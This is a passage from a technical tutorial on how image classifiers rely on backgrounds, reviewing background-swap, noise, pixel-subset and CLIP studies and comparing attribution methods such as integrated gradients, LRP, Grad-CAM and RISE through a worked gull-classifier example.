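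The control is imperfect because the paste marks are more conspicuous in Mixed-Rand, which may inflate the gap. For example, a rim of blue sky around a gull blends into another blue sky but forms a bright outline against a forest. Two other features of the design make the gap too small. First, Mixed-Same can move a songbird from its hedge to the open sea, since both backgrounds count as "bird", so the gap doesn't measure reliance on the surroundings of a particular species. Second, the background class drawn at random for Mixed-Rand is sometimes the right one. Mixed-Next avoids the second problem, and the IN-9L network scored 18.7 points lower on it than on Mixed-Same, compared with 14.3 points lower on Mixed-Rand.

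Xiao and colleagues also checked each test picture with the network trained on the Original images of ImageNet-9. They counted a picture as needing its background if the network labelled the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version wrongly, which happened for about 35 percent of pictures. This count has no Mixed-Same control. Accuracy fell by 32.4 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, but it also fell by 12.2 points between Original and Mixed-Same, where the new background still suits the class. The difference is 20.2 points, so a safer estimate is that about a fifth of the pictures needed a background from the right class. The original background misled the network in only 3 percent of cases, where it labelled the object correctly on a random background but wrongly on the original one.

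A search for the most damaging backgrounds found that, for 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the IN-9L network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background did this to 52 percent of the objects that weren't insects. These are worst cases, because the search could try many backgrounds on each object and one success was enough. With random backgrounds, the same network still labelled 75.6 percent of the pictures correctly.

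Training on Mixed-Rand images closed the background gap, as the last row of the table shows. It raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 53.6 to 71.5 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12.7 points. The improvement must come mostly from breaking the link between background and class, rather than from training on images with ragged edges. Mixed-Same images have the same edges, and a network trained on them scored only 51.4 percent on Mixed-Rand.

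More accurate ImageNet networks tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also tended to have smaller gaps. A network can apparently learn more about backgrounds while relying on them less when the object is visible.

An analyst with a single gull photograph can run a small version of this test by pasting the gull onto skies from other gull photographs, then onto backgrounds from other classes, and comparing the average probability the classifier gives "gull" in each case.

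### Hiding the object

Swapping backgrounds tests whether the background affects a classifier's output when the object is also present. To measure how much information the background holds by itself, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the three versions without objects. These networks reached about 40 to 50 percent accuracy on the original photographs, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

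Not all of that accuracy comes from the background. A black rectangle hides the object but reveals its size, and a silhouette also reveals its shape. A network trained on Only-FG, which contains no backgrounds, still labelled about 23 percent of the object-free pictures correctly, probably from the size of the covered area. Networks trained and tested on silhouettes reached 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for the tiled version, which reveals less about the object. Xiao and colleagues chose simple tiling over a neural network that fills in missing regions because such a network might have learned to associate flowers with insects and painted an insect into the gap.

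Without retraining on backgrounds, the IN-9L ResNet-50 labelled 43.6 percent of the tiled pictures correctly, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 labelled 17.8 percent correctly. The ImageNet network may be at a disadvantage because its 1,000 classes include "seashore", which is a reasonable label for a picture from which a gull has been removed.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a picture's framing matters by masking the box around the main object and showing networks the rest at different scales and positions. With the standard framing, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 correctly labeled 13.4 percent of the pictures. Counting a picture as correct if any framing succeeded raised the figure to 45.23 percent.

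That second figure is an upper bound, because only someone who already knows the right label can tell which framing succeeded. In practice, the network would have to give a single answer without that information. Repeated attempts also succeed by chance. Taesiri and colleagues calculate that 324 different guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one 32.4 percent of the time. For the test without objects they used a shorter list of framings, apparently 168 for this network, which would lower the chance rate to about 17 percent.

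The scoring was also lenient, because it used corrected labels that can name several objects in one picture, so a boat behind a masked gull might count as a correct answer. With the original single labels, the best-framing figure was 39.7 percent. A second gull outside the masked box would also help the classifier. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting such pictures from their test set.

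### Adding noise to the object or the background

Hiding a region removes all of its content, whereas adding noise leaves the content partly visible and lets the experimenter increase the damage gradually. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues added noise to images from a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Paid workers had outlined every object.

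For an image $x$, let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and let $n$ be an array of random numbers. The two test images are

$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot (1-m)),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and "clip" keeps the brightnesses within the allowed range. Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels and drew the noise ten times at each level, which comes to about 350,000 trials per network.

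Some networks tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls. To compare them, the study defines relative foreground sensitivity. With $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$ as the accuracies under noise on the object and on the background, and $\bar{a}$ as their average,

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 90 percent with a noisy background and 70 percent with a noisy object. Two accuracies that average 80 percent can differ by at most 40 points (100 and 60), so the actual difference of 20 points gives a sensitivity of 20/40, or 0.5. If the accuracies are 60 and 40 percent, the same difference gives only 0.2, because two accuracies that average 50 percent can differ by as much as 100 points. A negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object does.

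Noise on the object usually hurt more than noise in the background, but the exceptions included birds. Ships and birds had low foreground sensitivity in every network compared, and for many individual pictures background noise did more harm. ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest sensitivity to the object relative to the background. Xiao and colleagues had also found that adversarial training did not reduce the background gap, so these results give little support to the common hope that it makes networks attend to objects.

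In transformers, relative foreground sensitivity rose as the noise increased, while in ResNets it stayed roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can rely less on damaged regions. In a second experiment, whose results are consistent with this, they painted the backgrounds grey and trained a new final layer on each network's features, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Accuracy stayed high only for the transformers.

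This experiment also shows a weakness of the noise test. In the ResNets, painting the background grey seems to have disturbed the features of the object, even though the object itself was unchanged. Accuracy can therefore fall under background noise either because the network lost evidence it was using or because the disturbance spread to its processing of the object. Noise tests are good for comparing networks and classes, but swapping backgrounds with a same-class control gives better evidence about reliance on a particular background.

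Moayeri and colleagues also checked whether attribution maps would have revealed these differences. They used Grad-CAM, which draws coarse maps from a late layer of the network, and measured how well the bright areas matched the object outlines. The match was similar across networks whose relative foreground sensitivity differed widely. The maps were more useful for finding suspicious pictures. Those with the least attribution on the object included ships with prominent water and birds with prominent twigs or feeders.

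### Searching for the smallest sufficient set of pixels

The tests so far require someone to outline the object in advance. Carter and colleagues instead let a search choose the pixels. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a threshold when all the others are masked. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs they used a procedure called backward selection:

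1. Start with the whole image. Mask each pixel in turn, replacing it with the average value over all images, and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until none are left.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, the last one removed coming back first, until the confidence reaches the threshold again.

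A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about half a million runs of the network. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels would take about four billion, so Carter and colleagues used gradients for ImageNet. One backward pass estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence. The program masks the 100 pixels with the most favourable estimates and repeats, which takes about 900 passes.

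Running the final subset through the network then confirms that it is sufficient. The subset may be larger than necessary, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and masking a pixel is a large change.

With this batched version, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9 percent of an ImageNet picture to stay at least 90 percent confident. The class averages ranged from 1.1 percent for "bearskin" to 40 percent for "English foxhound". The chosen pixels often lay near the borders of the picture and outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a street sign, they lay in the sky.

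Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. The table shows how well new networks did when trained on the chosen pixels, as accuracy in percent on matching test images:

| Network and share of pixels kept | Full images | Pixels chosen by the search | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
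| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |

Four people who saw only 5 percent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Even with half the pixels visible, they reached only 68 percent.

### What the pixel subsets prove

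The experiments do not fully support the conclusion that networks decide mainly from scattered background pixels and that these pixels are nearly as informative as the whole picture.

The random subsets already account for most of the ImageNet result. A random tenth of a 299 by 299 picture is about 9,000 pixels spread evenly over the scene, as many as in a complete 95 by 95 picture, so it isn't surprising that a network can learn to recognise objects from them. The search added only 7 points for Inception v3. When the network was allowed five answers per picture, the random pixels did slightly better than those chosen by the search, with 85.4 percent against 83.7.

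Masked pictures are also very different from the pictures seen by a network trained only on whole ones. The ordinary Inception v3 scored 0.75 percent on random subsets, while a new network trained on them scored 64.5 percent. A search through such images may well find some that produce high confidence for reasons peculiar to one network. On CIFAR-10, networks were on average slightly more confident in the chosen subsets than in the full pictures.

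The subsets also transferred poorly between networks. A ResNet-18 labelled 94.8 percent of its own subsets correctly, but a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, labelled only 25.8 percent of them correctly. The figures were 29.2 percent for a ResNet-20 and 27.5 percent for a VGG16 (an older CNN). A subset therefore describes how one trained network behaves under masking. An analyst can still use it to explain that network, but the poor transfer is evidence against treating it as a general pattern in the data.

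The accuracy of newly trained networks is also hard to interpret because the choice of pixels may leak the answer. For example, if a search kept pixels on the left whenever the first network predicted "gull" and pixels on the right whenever it predicted "aeroplane", a new network could score well from their positions, even if their colours were meaningless. The real search has no such rule, but it selects pixels that preserve the first network's answer, so their positions and colours can contain information about that answer.

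Results that Carter and colleagues present as reassuring look to me like signs of such a leak. A ResNet-20 trained on whole pictures reached 92.5 percent accuracy. Trained on only the 5 percent of pixels chosen by a ResNet-18, it reached 94.9 percent, almost exactly the score of the ResNet-18 that chose them. A ResNet-18 fell from 95.2 percent on whole pictures to 92.5 percent on pixels chosen by a ResNet-20. The accuracy follows the network that chose the pixels, as it would if the new network were learning to infer the first one's answers from its choice of pixels.

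Carter and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that the subsets hold predictive signals that any architecture can use, which could also be true. A direct test would keep the chosen positions, paint every chosen pixel white, and train a network on the resulting images. Any accuracy above chance would have to come from the positions. Choosing each picture's pixels using the preferences of a different class would test for a leak through colour as well as position.

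The finding about image borders depends on the search method. If a bird's beak and wing are each enough to keep the classifier confident, the search can discard either one early, and a tiny difference decides which survives. On CIFAR-10, the subsets from a ResNet-20 clustered along the bottom edge, but moved towards the centre once Carter and colleagues made the program break ties at random. The batched gradient search on CIFAR-10 produced subsets concentrated at the edges. The only ImageNet results come from the batched search, so the concentration at the borders there may come partly from the search itself.

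Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every subset is sufficient whichever search found it. But as with the frequency masks, this doesn't show that the classifier relies on the subset. To test whether it relies on the borders, the analyst would cover them and, for comparison, an equal area elsewhere.

Misclassified pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the network's lower confidence in them should have made the subsets larger. An unusually small subset is therefore a reason to look at a decision more closely, even while these questions remain open.

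### CLIP-type models

Most of these experiments used networks trained only on ImageNet. CLIP and similar models instead classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a gull". The older results on how much these models use backgrounds look contradictory. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP training lowered relative foreground sensitivity, which suggests more dependence on backgrounds. But when Taesiri and colleagues masked everything outside the box around the object, a large CLIP model's accuracy fell only from 80.7 to 78.6 percent, while a ResNet-50's fell from 82.6 to 72.9 percent.

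These findings are compatible. Relative foreground sensitivity compares the harm from noise on the object with the harm from noise on the background, so it can be low because noise on the object does little harm. The box also contains some background around the object, which may be all the context CLIP needs. Zooming in on the centre of difficult pictures helped the ImageNet-trained networks but hurt CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some surroundings to recognise an object, though they also consider that it may already do the equivalent of zooming internally.

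More recent measurements come from Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*. They examined a benchmark called CounterAnimals, which sorts animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is supposed to contain unusual backgrounds, so people have taken the difference in accuracy as a measure of background reliance. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether backgrounds really caused the errors. Their method has four steps:

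1. Divide the picture into patches and group those that CLIP represents similarly, so that the water might form one group and the bird another.
2. Block one group at a time inside the network, so that its patches can't contribute to the final representation of the picture.
3. Measure how much the match between picture and description falls. Groups that cause a large fall get a large share of the credit.
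4. Compare the resulting map with outlines of the object. If the map for a wrong answer overlaps mainly with the background, count the error as background-driven.

Blocking patches inside the network avoids the black or grey areas that make other masking tests hard to interpret. On CounterAnimals, CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1 percent of the easy pictures and 46.6 percent of the hard ones, but the share of errors attributed to the background was nearly the same, at 6.2 and 7.3 percent. On ImageNet it was 9.1 percent. Confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, accounted for far more of the errors, at 60 percent on CounterAnimals and 47 percent on ImageNet.

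This is good evidence that the easy and hard sets differ in more than their backgrounds. It doesn't show that CLIP hardly uses backgrounds, because the percentages cover only errors. In one example, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, mainly from the water around it. A correct answer like this may become an error if the background changes.

Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to change the background of each object to 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others, so the average is a poor estimate of the drop for any one class.

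The 23.8 points are not comparable with a background gap because the test has no equivalent of Mixed-Same. The editing model may have changed the objects while redrawing the scenes, and the paper's own argument against inferring background reliance from accuracy alone also applies here. Having the editing model generate a new, typical background for each class would supply this control. The result shows that CLIP has trouble with objects in these regenerated scenes, and that backgrounds probably contribute more to its correct answers than the 9.1 percent of errors suggests.

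### When background use is a fault

Xiao and colleagues point out that people use context too, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. A white speck above a harbour is more likely to be a gull than a golf ball, so a classifier can reasonably take the harbour into account. Training on random backgrounds, which removes such cues, lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing misleading features also lowered accuracy and affected some groups more than others.

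Whether this reliance is acceptable depends largely on where people will use the classifier. In an archive of seabird photographs, the sea will still predict seabirds. But if an airport uses the classifier to detect gulls on the runway, every picture will contain tarmac, and a classifier that relies on sea or sky may miss the gulls. Average accuracy can stay high despite these misses if most test pictures have typical backgrounds, so the analyst should report accuracy on gulls against unusual backgrounds separately.

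Running the swap test separately on large, sharp gulls and on small, blurred ones can also show whether the classifier relies on the background only when the bird is hard to recognise, or even when it is clear. Sensible use of context would lower accuracy only on the blurred gulls. If the classifier labels a sharp, close-up gull an "aeroplane" because it is in front of an airport terminal, it is giving the background too much weight.

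Relying on the rulers in the skin cancer photographs is a fault for another reason, which would apply even if every clinic used them in the same way. The ruler indicates that a dermatologist was already suspicious, so a classifier that responds to it repeats that suspicion, though its output looks like an independent finding.

If the classifier uses the sky, the analyst should keep the sky in the attribution map, whether or not the classifier ought to use it.

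## How attribution methods give credit to edges, textures and backgrounds

Once the tests have shown which cues the gull classifier uses, the analyst can compare an attribution map with the results. The gradient map is one option, but other methods can give the same pixel very different credit for the same decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the inputs. Much of this disagreement comes from the methods' formulas. Whatever the classifier has learned, a method that multiplies gradients by brightness favours bright areas, and a method that compares the photograph with a blurred copy favours edges.

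### Multiplying slopes by brightness

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

If the classifier is a weighted sum, each pixel's credit is its weight times its brightness, and the credits add up to the score, apart from any constant term. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes this as the reason linear models' decisions are transparent. For a row of pixels with brightnesses 9, 3, 7 and 1, the invented striped classifier, with weights 11, −9, 11 and −9, gives credits of 99, −27, 77 and −9, which sum to its score of 140.

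Multiplying each slope by the pixel's brightness copies the picture into the map. If a classifier just adds up brightnesses, all its slopes are 1 and the map is the photograph, including every feather bar and sharp edge. In a smooth background, the credit follows the brightness. A white sky can get a lot of credit, but a black night sky gets none, even if the classifier relies on its darkness. Any grain in the slopes also shows up more strongly in a bright sky than in a dark one.

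Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route to pixel credits. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its credit among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. A unit with a credit of 4 and incoming contributions of 6 and 2 passes back 3 and 1. In the version known as the ε-rule, unit $i$ receives

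$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ and $R_j$ is the credit of unit $j$. The number ε keeps the division stable when the contributions nearly cancel, but some credit disappears in the process. With ε = 1, the unit in the example passes back only 2.67 and 0.89.

The αβ-rule divides the credit separately among positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$:

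$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

A common choice is α = 2 and β = −1. Some researchers use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final layer of its tissue-image classifiers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

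Sarpong and Commey note that LRP's ε-rule gives the same map as gradient times input in networks that have no constant terms and whose units are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. In these networks, the ε-rule copies textures, edges and bright backgrounds into the map just as gradient times input does. The αβ-rule gives a different result where large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, as they can across a fine texture. The ε-rule then assigns large credits of opposite signs to neighbouring pixels, while the αβ-rule limits the size of these credits. At a sharp edge, the bright side usually makes the larger contributions and gets the larger credits. A black pixel contributes nothing, so it gets no credit under either rule.

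### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Gradient times input has the same problem with saturation as the gradient map. Suppose the gull score rises by 2 for each unit of beak sharpness until the sharpness reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. A beak with a sharpness of 0.8 gets no credit, although it produced the whole score.

Integrated gradients solves this by collecting slopes along a path. It starts from a baseline, a reference image $x'$ that stands for "feature absent", and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$:

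$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The beak's slope is 2 over the first 0.5 of the path from a baseline sharpness of 0, and 0 over the remaining 0.3. The average slope is 1.25, and multiplying it by the path's length of 0.8 gives a credit of 1. In general, the credits add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score.

The credit therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the classifier. Take a linear classifier that gives a background pixel a weight of 2, and let the pixel's brightness be 0.6:

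- A black baseline gives $2 \times (0.6 - 0) = 1.2$.
- A blurred copy of the photograph, in which the pixel is also 0.6, gives $2 \times (0.6 - 0.6) = 0$.
- A white baseline gives $2 \times (0.6 - 1) = -0.8$, which looks bright again if the map shows absolute values.

The classifier is the same in all three cases. With the blurred baseline, the first factor in the formula is the photograph minus its blurred copy, which is a high-pass filtered version of the photograph. Textures and edges can get credit, but a smooth background gets almost none, however much the classifier relies on its colour. A map with a blurred baseline will therefore hide the classifier's reliance on a blue sky, even if the tests have shown it.

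The choice also affects the credits for the striped and rippled classifiers, whose gradient maps are identical. The table shows both classifiers' credits for the row 9, 3, 7, 1. The blurred baseline is the low-passed row 6, 6, 4, 4. The credits for the rippled classifier are accurate to within 0.01.

| | Gradient map | Integrated gradients, black baseline | Integrated gradients, blurred baseline |
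|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 99, −27, 77, −9 | 33, 27, 33, 27 |
| Rippled | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 9, 3, 7, 1 | 3, −3, 3, −3 |

Integrated gradients distinguishes the two classifiers because the ripple's rises and falls cancel along the path. A computer approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a limited number of points, and with only fifty, a ripple this fast could bring back some of the grain. The last map of the rippled classifier is grainy but not noisy, because pixel 1 is brighter by 3 than in the blurred row and that difference raises the score by 3.

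### Which baseline means "absent"?

With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit because they equal the baseline, so the map leaves out dark evidence such as the black wingtips of many gulls. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe a medical version of this problem. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, missing pressure waves can be a sign of disease, and they appear as low values. A baseline of zeros matches the diseased area, so that area gets no credit even though the map should highlight it.

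Averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline avoids this, but mid-grey pixels then get no credit. For the background pixel with a weight of 2, the average of 1.2 and −0.8 is 0.2, the same as from a mid-grey baseline.

A random-noise baseline has no fixed blind spot, but it adds specks to smooth areas of the attribution map. If two neighbouring sky pixels both have a brightness of 0.6 and a weight of 2, and the noise is 0.1 at one and 0.9 at the other, their credits are 1.0 and −0.6, a difference due only to the noise. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, show a map with false detail of this kind around a starfish. Averaging over several noise images reduces the specks but takes more computation.

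Geiger and colleagues also object that black, blurred and noisy images look nothing like the training images, so the slopes along the path may be unreliable. The expected gradients method uses training images as baselines and averages the results. Geiger and colleagues point out that these baselines show other patients' anatomy, and that blending two patients produces implausible images along the path.

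Their own solution is a counterfactual baseline, a version of the same image with the disease removed. They generated these baselines with two kinds of image model and report more faithful maps on three medical datasets. They also prove that with a perfect counterfactual, only the diseased pixels can receive credit, because everywhere else the image equals the baseline and the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

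That is also the weakness of the method, since anything the image model leaves unchanged gets no credit, even if the classifier relies on it. Suppose a skin cancer classifier relies on the ruler beside the lesion. If the image model removes the lesion but leaves the ruler, the map shows only the lesion. The score of the edited image, which serves as the baseline, can reveal this problem. Geiger and colleagues require a baseline whose score is close to neutral, and a classifier that relies on the ruler would still give the edited image a high cancer score. The analyst should therefore check the baseline's score and report it with the map.

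### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu and colleagues replaced the straight path with a gradual change of focus. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from an image so blurred that it contains no recognisable content and sharpens it step by step until it becomes the photograph. With $L_s$ as the photograph at blur strength $s$, the credit of a pixel at position $(u,v)$ is

$$\text{BlurIG}(u,v) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial S_c(L_s)}{\partial L_s(u,v)}\,\frac{\partial L_s(u,v)}{\partial s}\,ds.$$

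For each pixel, Blur Integrated Gradients multiplies the classifier's slope for the blurred image by the rate at which the pixel changes as the blur increases, and adds up the results over all levels of blur. For Gaussian blur, this rate is a quarter of the Laplacian, a filter that compares a pixel with its neighbours. The Laplacian is zero in an area of constant brightness and large at edges and spots, so the method multiplies the classifier's slopes by an edge map of the photograph at each level of blur.

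This shows the scale at which the credit arises. In a network trained on ImageNet, most of the credit for "maltese dog" arose when the standard deviation of the blur fell from 3 to 0, and most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" when it fell from 6 to 3. Dogs and bridges take up similar amounts of space in these photographs, so object size doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network needs fine detail to tell dog breeds apart. An analyst could use the same breakdown to check whether the gull score depends on feather bars or on the bird's outline.

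The credits in Blur Integrated Gradients add up to the photograph's score minus the score of the fully blurred image, which is a uniform area of the photograph's average colour, although Xu and colleagues say that their method needs no baseline. For a linear classifier, the map is identical to that of ordinary integrated gradients with this uniform image as the baseline. In a photograph that is mostly sky, the average colour is close to the sky's, so the sky gets little credit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a difference of this kind in their maps of a baboon, where integrated gradients with a greyscale baseline emphasised the pink face and Blur Integrated Gradients emphasised the shape of the head and limbs.

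Their main argument for blurring is mathematical. Gaussian blur never makes a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker, and under a few conditions on symmetry and continuity it is the only filter with this property. Blending with noise creates new spots. They argue that a path that only destroys image structure should produce no false credit.

The theorem applies to the picture's brightness, not to what the classifier treats as evidence. Blurring can add evidence for "gull", for example, if the classifier uses defocus as a cue. When Xu and colleagues blurred photographs of lemons in the same study, the classifier's most frequent wrong answer just before it settled on "lemon" was "ping-pong ball". As they blurred recordings of a violin, a sound classifier changed its answer to "synthesizer" and then to "singing bowl". They reasonably regard such changes as a sign that the path is natural,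 but blurring has also raised the scores of classes absent from the original.

A test of the path's naturalness used 50 images from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label the classifier gave before the right one. The average distance between the two labels on a tree of word meanings was 8.59 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 9.17 for integrated gradients from noise. The difference was barely significant, with a test statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660.

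They also compared the maps with boxes around ImageNet objects and outlines of damage in retina photographs. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random pixel inside the box or outline gets more credit than a random one outside it. F1 is another measure of overlap.

| | ImageNet AUC | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
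| Integrated gradients, noise | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.729 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

XRAI, which pools credits over segments of the image, did best on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues write that their own method does better on the retina photographs, but it does so only on AUC. Three versions of integrated gradients scored higher on F1, and there were only 141 photographs.

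None of these scores measures faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on pixels outside the box. A small check in the same study provides better evidence. For a container that the classifier identified as "eggnog", Blur Integrated Gradients marked the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked the top of the container. The classifier identified similar containers without the packaging label as "water jug". This supports the Blur Integrated Gradients map, though removing the label from the original photograph would have been a more direct test.

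### Coarse maps and masks

Grad-CAM avoids fine grain by working on a late convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. The layer consists of many small grids, called channels, and each channel responds to a certain kind of image content. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the score over each channel $A^k$, uses the result as the channel's weight, and adds up the weighted channels:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\right)$$

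Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In a ResNet-50 with a 224 by 224 pixel input, the last grid is 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to an area 32 pixels wide.

An attribution map computed from a late layer is too coarse to show feather bars a few pixels wide. It shows a similar smooth blob over the wing whether the classifier depends on the bars or on the wing's outline. Credit for a sharp edge spreads to both sides. Credit in a smooth sky is also hard to interpret. Units in a late layer combine information from a large part of the photograph, so a bright cell over the sky may come from the gull beside it. Xu and colleagues found the maps too coarse to show the shape of a starfish. In a photograph of a diseased retina, they kept the negative values and found nothing else critical to the diagnosis in the area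 of abnormal blood vessels.

Occlusion covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the class score falls, without using gradients. The colour of the cover acts as a baseline. A grey square on a blue sky removes the blue but adds four sharp edges, and the score may change because of either. A square in the surrounding blue changes almost nothing, so a smooth background gets almost no credit. Covering a bird's textured wing with its average colour removes the feather bars but keeps the overall colour. Each patch gets one number, so the map loses any detail smaller than a patch, and a patch that crosses the bird's outline mixes object and background.

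RISE covers many random parts of the photograph at once. It draws $N$ random masks $m_n$ that are close to 1 where the photograph stays visible and close to 0 where it goes dark, and it gives each pixel the average score of the images in which the pixel was visible:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot m_n)\,m_{n,i}$$

Here $p$ is the average visibility of a pixel. The masks come from small random grids enlarged to the size of the photograph, so RISE also blurs fine textures and edges.

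A linear classifier shows what this average does to a background. If RISE masks each pixel independently and uses a very large number of masks, the credit of a pixel with weight $w_i$ is

$$R_i = (1-p)\,w_i x_i + p\,S_c.$$

A pixel that the classifier ignores has a weight of zero but still gets a credit of $p\,S_c$, which is 5 if the score is 10 and half the pixels are visible. An ignored sky is therefore not black in the raw map, and only differences between pixels are meaningful. With a limited number of masks, some parts of the sky will by chance be visible together with the gull more often than others. These parts appear as blotches, which fade as more masks are used.

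### Credit for a suppressor

All of these methods can give credit to a suppressor, such as the sky pixel that records only how bright the day is. A small example that goes back to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, shows how. Input 1 is the label plus a disturbance, and input 2 is the disturbance alone. The label is +1 or −1 and is independent of the disturbance. The best model subtracts the second input from the first:

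$$\text{score} = x_1 - x_2 = (\text{label} + \text{disturbance}) - \text{disturbance} = \text{label}$$

With a label of 1 and a disturbance of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the score is 1. The methods distribute the credit as follows:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 and 0 | 4 | −3 |
| LRP, ε close to 0 | 4 | −3 |
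| Occlusion, covered inputs set to 0 | 4 | −3 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = −1 | 2 | −1 |
| RISE, half the inputs visible | 2.5 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 |

Input 2 alone gives no information about the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important input as one with a statistical link to the label, so by that definition the credit of −3 is a mistake. But the model needs input 2. Without it, the score would be 4 instead of 1, and for a label of −1 with the same disturbance, the score would be 2, which has the wrong sign. Input 2 is therefore evidence, and a map that shows it is faithful.

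The last row of the table uses a counterfactual baseline, an image with the same disturbance and no label signal. The suppressor gets zero credit because its value is the same in both images. For a photograph of the gull, the baseline would be an empty scene under the same light. The map would show what the gull adds to the scene, but not that the model corrects for the light.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* examines methods that use statistics of the training data to assign zero to suppressors. One of them, the activation pattern, computes the covariance between each input and the model's score, which in the example is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. But an input can get credit even if changing it has no effect on the model. Suppose a third input is a perfect copy of the label but the model gives it a weight of zero. Its covariance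 with the score is 1, so it gets as much credit as the first input. The analyst could therefore use the pattern to find out whether the sky is informative, but not whether the classifier uses it.

### The watermark study

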